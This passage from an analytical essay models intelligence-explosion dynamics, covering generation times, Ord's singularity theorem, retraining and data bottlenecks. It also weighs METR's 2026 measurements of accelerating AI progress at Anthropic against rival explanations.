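Burtsev also compares three invented research networks, each with three participants. In the most open one, every participant is below 1 on its own and research effort is 20% below the reference level, yet the gap between AGI and ASI is the shortest, at about 2.8 years. The gap is 6.1 years in a network of closed laboratories and about four and a half years in a global competition between blocs, which has 20% more effort than the reference level and reaches AGI first, after nine years. The networks also differ in how long improvements take to feed back, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

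### The missing measurements

Burtsev says existing evidence can't separate a, χ and σ. Nobody has good estimates of the transfers between laboratories either. Knowing the ratio of χa to σ would be enough, and Cunningham and colleagues have in effect roughly estimated it. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has the same form as R, so their calculation of about 0.6, described earlier, is an estimate of R with x measured by algorithmic efficiency. But it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

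In Tadepalli's calibrated task model, an explosion requires AI to become efficient fast enough to supply more research labour, and to learn new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold back progress. The returns to efficiency and capability must both exceed 1. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

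The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of this uncertainty than all the simulations' other inputs combined, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. This is consistent with speed and amplification being separate, because Tadepalli compares efficiency growth with the growth of research inputs, so fast progress is evidence of strong returns only if research inputs have grown more slowly.

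Companies have begun to publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. These figures could help separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra resources. But the share of research that AI performs doesn't measure how much more a better AI would contribute, and none of the three directly measures how quickly research is getting harder.

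Access to private data has not removed the difficulty. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the company's acceleration. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

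## How long each round of improvement takes, and what limits the speed

Most of the calculations so far have ignored the time between an improvement and its use in making the next one. For example, the small laboratory with an R of 1.2 reaches infinite efficiency in year 50 only if every gain helps with research immediately. If each gain instead takes six months to help, research in any half-year uses the AI of the previous half-year. That AI's efficiency was finite, so efficiency stays finite at every date.

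Delays like this are normal, because developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help them build another. Improvement therefore comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The slow and fast versions of Fermi's chain reaction differed only in generation time, since each round multiplied the number of neutrons by the same factor in both.

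### Smooth equations and separate rounds

An equation such as dA/dt = kA^p treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. This is often harmless. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and Ord notes that people often don't hear such steps. In AI development, a step might last months. The equation for separate rounds is

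Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where Aₙ is the level after n rounds and f(Aₙ) is the amount that the next round adds.

The table compares the earlier hyperbola, which grows by 0.5A² a year, with two versions that grow in rounds. A yearly round adds 0.5A², and a monthly round adds a twelfth of that.

| Years | Smooth equation | Monthly rounds | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
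| 1.5 | 4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | infinite | 11 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | – | 88,000 | 2.6 |
| 3 | – | over 200 digits | 6.1 |

The smooth equation approximates the monthly version fairly well for about eighteen months. Six months later, the smooth equation reaches infinity, while the monthly version has reached only 11. The monthly version passes 88,000 six months after that, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds come before any date and each adds a finite amount.

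The same is true however much a round adds. If each round adds e^A, growth is tetrational, so A rises like a tower of exponents that gains one level every round. With yearly rounds and a start at 1, A is 3.7 after one year, 45 after two and 32 quintillion after three. After four years it has about 14 quintillion digits but is still finite. In the smooth version of this equation, A reaches infinity in four and a half months.

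*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* also starts from a model with separate updates, then gets smooth equations by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. This makes the mathematics much easier, but it assumes away the time each update takes, which determines whether a singularity is possible.

### Ord's theorem

Rounds can lead to a singularity if they keep getting shorter, because infinitely many of them may then fit into a finite time. Ord proves that singular growth requires two things, and that together they are enough:

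- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite number.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. If the nth round lasts 1/2^n years, the rounds take ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, and all of them finish within one year. If the nth round lasts 1/n years, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit. A million rounds take 14 years and a billion take 21. The dividing line between these two cases is the same as in the blow-up condition.

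Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, so growth is tetrational but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in finite time.

The result looks much less alarming when we put dates on the two processes, and anyone living through them would call the one without a singularity the explosion. Suppose the first round takes a year and A starts at 1. The process without a singularity produces a number with 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. The process with a singularity takes about 100 years to reach the same number. Ten years before that, it has completed around 10^100 rounds, which have raised A by only about 231.

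The theorem is more useful for identifying the cause of singular growth. A curve can get steeper because each round adds more or because each round takes less time, and a smooth equation does not distinguish between the two. When growth comes in rounds, larger gains can make it faster than any exponential, but it can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds get shorter.

### Why a falling doubling time is not enough

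Few people outside the companies know how long their development rounds take, so it would be convenient to use the doubling time instead. If a round of length T multiplies capability by m, the doubling time during that round is T/log₂(m). A one-second round that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

If every round of improvement takes a year, capability is still finite at the end of each year, even if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The rounds contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. An analyst who measured the doubling time once a year might add up 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … and wrongly expect a singularity after 24 months. That sum includes only one doubling from each year, but the fourth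 year alone contains eight.

A doubling time that falls towards zero shows that growth is super-exponential, but finding out whether growth could be singular requires measuring the rounds of improvement themselves.

### How delay limits amplification

The generation time matters even to people who don't care about infinity. In Burtsev's model, a small lead grows when the reproduction number R is above 1, and more research effort makes it grow faster. But there is a limit. An improvement has to go through a whole development cycle before it comes back R times as large, so a lead can't multiply by more than R in one delay. If the delay is τ, the growth rate of the lead is always below

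ln R / τ

If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a lead takes at least ten months to double. The next table uses solutions to Burtsev's equation with a σ of 1 to show how quickly extra effort stops helping. A pace of 1 means that x, his logarithmic measure of capability, rises by 1 a year.

| Pace of research | Lead doubles in (no delay) | Lead doubles in (six-month delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 28 months |
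| 10 | 1.7 months | 12.2 months |
| 100 | 5 days | 10.5 months |
| Unlimited | at once | 10.3 months |

Increasing the pace from 10 to 100 saves less than two months. Halving the delay would cut the limit from ten months to five without any extra research.

Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay but did not measure it. In his scenarios, the delay ranges from 0.3 years for closed laboratories with quick internal cycles to one year for competing blocs that have to copy each other's advances. At an R of 1.5, the shortest time in which a lead can double is therefore between 6 and 21 months, depending on the delay.

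The limit applies to how fast a lead grows relative to the path the laboratory would otherwise have followed. It doesn't cap progress itself, since a laboratory that does ten times as much research still moves along its path much faster. Because x is a logarithm, if a lead in x doubles every ten months, the advantage in efficiency grows as a double exponential. Ord finds the same pattern in equations with a fixed delay, which can produce super-exponential growth but never a singularity.

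### How long the loops take

AI could speed up its own development through several loops, and a round takes far longer in some than in others. The table's figures for scaffolding and lithography come from Ord, and the rest come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| Loop | What a round involves | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Rewriting the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps | Seconds |
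| Post-training | Training an existing model further | Days to months |
| Pretraining | Training a new model from scratch | About three months for the training run |
| Chip design | Fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of new chips | Many months |
| Chip factories | Building new plants | Years |
| Lithography | Inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips | Decades |

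The delay would hardly matter if the shortest loop could sustain an explosion by itself, but Ord thinks this very unlikely. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably find some improvements, but it would soon run out of them if the underlying model stayed the same. The short loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

Forethought's estimates show the same trade-off. It puts the chance that each loop alone would make progress accelerate at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Robots that build chip factories could also build more robots, so twice as many robots would produce about twice as much, without the steep diminishing returns of research. These estimates are very rough, but if they are even roughly right, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are the ones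 that take years to complete a cycle.

### Whether retraining would block an explosion

Pretraining is the loop people argue about most, because three months per round looks like a serious obstacle to a software-driven explosion. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note, Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

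He asks how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His best guess is five if retraining is ignored, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, developers must also halve the length of a training run, which they can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to get an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

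In this example, retraining lowers the feedback exponent from 1.2 to about 1.17. If the pace doubles after N doublings of software, the exponent is 1 + 1/N. Retraining changes N to N + 1, which lowers the exponent but always leaves it above 1. The effect is largest when feedback is strongest. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software, retraining means it takes two, and the exponent falls from 2 to 1.5.

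The argument works only if developers can keep halving the training time. Forethought estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient (40 doublings) before it reached physical limits. If one in six of those doublings went into shorter training, a 90-day run would eventually last 21 hours. That may be achievable for a model of fixed size, but a training run is a series of updates that each start from the previous one, so extra chips can't shorten it indefinitely. Davidson says that if developers can't spread training over enough chips, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

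His spreadsheet models give a larger delay. They start when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is doubling roughly every month. In the versions with retraining, half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous training. Each entry is the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
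|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long in the spreadsheets, compared with 20% longer in the simpler calculation. Davidson explains that the simpler calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheets start with fast progress and training runs that are still long. Retraining would therefore slow progress more if AI took over research suddenly than if it did so gradually. With 100-day runs, he thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

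Both spreadsheets can reach infinity because they treat training as a continuous flow. If training runs have an unavoidable minimum length, Ord's theorem rules out reaching infinity, and the dates in the table are better read as the time by which that minimum would have become the main limit on the speed of improvement.

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around long training runs, including better scaffolding, short bursts of fine-tuning and direct changes to a finished model. Developers could also use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last, training times could approach zero. But runs could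 get shorter every time and never fall below a week. Even training times that approach zero don't guarantee a singularity. If each run took 60 days divided by its number in the sequence (60, 30, 20, 15 and so on), the total time would still grow without limit, which would rule out a singularity. Eth and Davidson call the question open, accepting that the workarounds might fail and that shortening each run might use up the gains needed to keep progress accelerating.

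Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, a limit the trend would reach around 2027.

The length of a training run is limited because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose these improve what a day of training achieves at a combined rate of g a year, and a run keeps the algorithms and chips it started with. A run of length L that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months.

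This formula supports Davidson's argument. If algorithms improved at ten times that rate, the longest worthwhile run would be about a month. Companies would have a strong reason to shorten training runs as progress sped up, even if nobody had planned for it. The past trend is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in an explosion, although it shows that companies have so far preferred bigger runs to quicker ones.

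### Data that gets harder to make

A related objection is that each new generation of AI would need better training data than people can provide. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this would slow progress in two ways. First, today's models learn a technique from a huge number of human-written explanations and programs, and none would exist for a technique that AI has just invented. Second, once AI is better than the best human experts, companies can no longer improve its data by hiring those experts, so AI has to create better examples itself.

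According to Forethought, these handicaps make every step harder by about the same amount. Each step might take 50% longer, but if each would have been quicker than the one before, that remains true. In Ord's terms, multiplying every generation time by 1.5 can't turn a finite total time into an infinite one.

The weak point is the assumption that the data problem slows every round by the same factor. Suppose each round would otherwise take half as long as the last, but this factor grows by 50% every round. Each round then takes 75% as long as the last, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If the factor doubles every round, the two effects cancel and the rounds stay the same length. Forethought gives reasons to think that AI could produce data of better than human quality, for example by thinking longer about each answer, but nobody has measured how quickly this gets harder as the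 quality rises.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is particularly likely, because every loop seems to have some step that takes a minimum amount of time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how growth would proceed with such a floor if each round improved capability by a constant percentage. The table illustrates his four phases with invented numbers.

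In this example, each round improves capability by 50% and takes twelve months while people do the research. AI begins to take over at month 0, and each round is then 20% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Capability cannot exceed a million times its starting level, and gains shrink as it approaches that limit.

| Phase | Months | Length of a round | Growth per year | Capability at the end |
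|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | Before 0 | 12 months | 1.5-fold | 1 |
| Transition | 0 to 44 | Falls from 9.6 months to 1 | Rises to 130-fold | 86 |
| Machine speed | 44 to 56 | 1 month | About 130-fold | 11,000 |
| Saturation | After 56 | 1 month | Falls towards none | Approaches 1 million |

During the transition, the growth rate keeps rising, so growth becomes more explosive in the strict sense. At machine speed the rate is constant again, and the curve is the original exponential at twelve times its old speed, which is an ordinary speed-up. Whether the growth rate is still rising therefore depends on when it is measured, and the answer would differ between month 30 and month 50 of the same explosion.

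Most of the growth happens after the acceleration has ended. Capability rises 86-fold during the 44-month transition and about 130-fold in the following year.

An analyst could easily mistake the transition for the approach to a singularity. If rounds had kept getting 20% shorter, their total length would have been 48 months. In month 40, the analyst could fit that pattern to eight completed rounds and predict a singularity eight months later, and nothing in the data would contradict it. Ord points out that there might be a warning sign if the length of rounds levelled off gradually instead of hitting the floor all at once. The growth rate would then still be rising near the end of the transition, but by less each year.

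### Ceilings on capability and on speed

The final phase depends on where capability levels off. Ord lists several reasons an intelligence explosion could stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions sometimes assume it would stop only there. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms, and some skills may lack good training data. The first AI systems in the chain could also have some weakness that their successors never overcome, so two explosions that began with different systems might end at very different levels.

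Jones's equation for research has no such ceiling, because progress in it can slow but never stops. To represent a ceiling, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first and grows until it cancels the rest:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Progress stops where f(A) equals K. For the hyperbola with f(A) = 0.5A², a K of 5,000 puts the ceiling at A = 100.

Forethought guesses that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, with about six more from better chip technology and five from expanding chip production on Earth. It also suggests a theoretical top speed about 100 times the recent pace. Effective computing, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would then double about once a day instead of about once every three months. At that speed, 40 doublings would take less than six weeks rather than ten years, so the machine-speed phase could end before a government finished consulting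 on it. Forethought stresses that technical or human bottlenecks could keep the real maximum well below this.

Hardware can also limit the speed. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power grows by about 28% a year. If eight times as much as AGI needs is available when software reaches the AGI level, hardware never slows progress. If only twice as much is available, computing power must grow another fifty-fold, which takes nearly 16 years, about four years longer than the software would have needed. Computing power for AI has recently grown much faster, increasing 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the fifty-fold increase would take about four years.

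*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes deliberately using limits of this kind, such as caps on power, throttles on data flow and compulsory evaluations, as controls that could keep growth within a chosen bound. A compulsory evaluation also sets a minimum generation time. If every new model had to go through two months of testing before it could work on its successor, each round would take at least two months, and singular growth would be impossible. Growth could still be very fast, because each round could bring a huge improvement.

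### When the phases would look different

Ord's four phases depend on each round bringing the same percentage gain, which he considers plausible but doesn't try to establish. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth at the floor would be linear. If the percentage gains kept getting larger, say 50% in one month, 60% in the next and 70% in the one after, the growth rate would keep rising even with rounds of constant length. Growth would then become more and more explosive until it approached a ceiling, but it would never be singular.

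A low limit on capability would remove the machine-speed phase, the period of steady exponential growth at the higher speed. With a limit of 50 in the numerical example, capability would level off while rounds were still getting shorter.

The generation time could also go back up, because developers have good reason to use the quickest loops first and turn to slower ones when the quick ones stop producing gains. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, and slower growth driven by better chips and more factories follows later. Each loop might accelerate and level off separately. In another scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves. Growth starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, limited by the time it takes to build factories, and eventually reaches a doubling time of months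 or less because the physical limits are far away.

To tell these cases apart, people would need to know how long each loop takes and whether that time is falling. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers.

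## What measurements of AI progress show so far

Outside researchers don't have figures for the length of each round, so they get most of their evidence about acceleration from test scores plotted against time. METR had what it described as unprecedented access to evidence about acceleration when it studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

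The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic said its redactions of the key evidence were meant to withhold details that could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly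 how much AI was speeding up the research.

### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then comparing the slopes.

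| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Changing the assumptions about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore a better guide to what the index alone can establish, and its low end would mean that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

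METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively and subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on AI's share.

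A doubling matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated" progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that document had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, an estimate of 1.97 or 2 cannot show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling.

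### A jump, a steeper line or a rising slope

One unusually good model can raise a company's scores once without changing how fast they rise afterward. If the scores instead follow a steeper straight line from then on, progress has sped up. If the slope keeps increasing, growth is intensifying, at least on the index's scale.

Fitting two lines can show that progress became faster, but not whether it is still getting faster, because the second line gives only the average rate after the break. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 30 points over the following year. The rate might have doubled at once and stayed at 30 points a year, or it might have climbed steadily from 15 to 45, which also averages 30.

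| Period | Steeper straight line, points a year | Steadily rising slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 15 | 15 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 30 | 22.5 |
| April to October 2026 | 30 | 37.5 |
| October 2026 to October 2027 | 30 | 60 |

The two sets of scores differ by less than four points in April 2026 and are equal again in October 2026. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend two or three points either way, so an analyst could easily fit a straight line to either set. By October 2027 the two sets are 30 points apart.

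A third segment would therefore show whether the company in this example sped up only once. A slope matching the second segment's would mean it had, while a clearly higher slope would mean progress had accelerated twice. The slope might still level off later, as it does at the end of the transition in Ord's four phases, so further segments would be needed to show how long the intensification lasted. Analysts can create a third segment today by cutting the last year in half, but each half then contains only a few models, and an error of three points changes a six-month slope by six points a year.

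Even a one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a faster rate of progress in Anthropic's public releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that these releases fit a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a jump alone much less plausible.

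A jump and a steeper line could also have happened together. LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. If so, part of the year's gain came only once, and the lasting speed-up is smaller than 1.9. dprkay expected a delay between a model's arrival and its effect on later models, which makes the timing of any break harder to interpret.

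### Record scores across the industry

Epoch AI's public index goes back far enough to include an earlier change of slope. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. A later period with growth above 14 points a year would be the missing third segment for the industry as a whole.

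Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four measures of progress. The analysts fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted scores over the next six months, then repeated this with more and more data.

On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models showed a single jump in performance, followed by a slope two to three times as steep. But several curves whose slope keeps rising also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Progress had accelerated, and the analysts had tested the right alternatives, but the data covered too short a period to distinguish a speed-up from intensification.

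The record has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend. The next table divides the recent records into three periods.

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to October 2025 | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 15 |
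| October 2025 to June 2026 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 18 |
| June to November 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 27 |

Over the last two periods together, the record rose by about 22 points a year, which is nearly 1.5 times the first rate and close to METR's 1.4 for all developers. The slope also rises twice, as it would if growth were intensifying. However, the second rise depends heavily on the score of one model, Claude Fable 5, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If the model's true score were at the top of that interval, the slope would fall from 23 in the second period to 20 in the third instead of rising. The table also starts and ends with record-setting models, whose scores are more likely than ordinary ones to have benefited from luck.

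### Time horizons near the top of the test

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days for the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, each about two-thirds of the one before. These periods overlap, so the figures are not the lengths of successive doublings. If they were, they would suggest the beginning of hyperbolic growth.

But the periods overlap, and a single speedup would produce the same pattern. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 210 days until the end of 2023 and then every 89 days. By late 2025, the average doubling time would be about 150 days counting from 2019, 110 from 2023, and 89 from 2024. The average falls because later starting dates leave out more of the slow years.

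Measuring AI progress in human working time may also have exaggerated the break. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time horizon by ten. Leading models crossed the easy range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. Crossing that range could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Rapid doubling at longer horizons would be more impressive than the multiples suggest.

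The estimates became much less precise as models approached the test's hardest tasks. In METR's January 2026 version, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or nearly eleven months of progress at 89 days per doubling, so this one measurement could hardly show whether the model arrived earlier or later than expected from the trend.

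Long-run trends are more reliable than individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A bias that grew with task length would change the doubling time as well as the horizons, and the paper could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

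*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

Results were worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next takes judgement and is a large part of research, so rapid gains on tasks with checkable answers may overstate how quickly AI is getting better at improving AI.

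### Rival explanations for the acceleration

The writer Benjamin Todd looked at the same problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring of 2026, when Mythos appeared to have brought six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's index. He thought it most likely that Anthropic was catching up, that the result was a fluke, or that the company had made an unusually large increase in training computation. He also considered that AI might have learned general skills for long tasks or might be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, either of which would make further acceleration more likely.

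In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment with a more detailed case for catching up that compared the companies separately. The industry's change of slope in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show no speed-up until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. Anthropic might have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) a year later than OpenAI did.

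This would explain a single change of slope without any help from AI researchers, and METR noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make Anthropic's later rise look larger. The explanation is weaker once Anthropic is in the lead, because a company that is only catching up should slow to the industry's pace when it reaches the front. Instead, Claude Fable 5.2 took the record further above the old trend. One model is weak evidence, and a company that adopted reinforcement learning late could have more to gain from it. But each further Anthropic record above the trend would count against this explanation.

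Todd suspected training computation partly because of price. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and no company can keep making its models five times as large every few months. METR's finding that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration makes Todd's suspicion less plausible for the year as a whole. But the finding covers only training, and as Tadepalli argued, more computing for experiments and for running AI researchers could still account for much of the acceleration.

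Another possibility is that companies have got better at training for what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's April analysis found acceleration on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none on the fourth, which is based on the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. The WeirdML data covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the analysts could have missed an acceleration. If this explanation is right, AI really has improved faster at checkable tasks, but the speed-up doesn't extend to all the abilities that research requires.

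Todd rejected AI help as the main cause because its effect seemed too small. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd preferred the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times. That gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing. METR's attribution of 80% to AI, made seven months later, implies a much larger effect. Either AI's help grew a lot after Todd wrote, or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

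Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on better algorithms and on more training computation. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing for experiments also matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up more of the easy improvements.

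When ideas get harder to find, a constant amount of help from AI can't sustain a doubled pace of progress, because researchers reach the harder problems sooner. AI's help has to keep growing just to keep the trend line straight. So a steeper straight line is compatible with rapidly improving AI assistance, and growing assistance doesn't by itself show that the slope will rise.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. He was impressed by how much research labour each gain in capability had added. Progress also roughly doubled in speed while computing kept growing at its old rate, which rules out the view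 that extra labour makes little difference unless computing also grows faster, though a shortage of computing is still possible later.

Davidson adds that the faster progress is evidence for strong feedback even if AI labour didn't cause it. If something else did, the same research effort produced more than expected, so the returns to research are higher than he had thought. This argument is fair if the other cause is a general improvement in research methods, but weaker if it is a single technique such as reinforcement learning, whose gains may run out.

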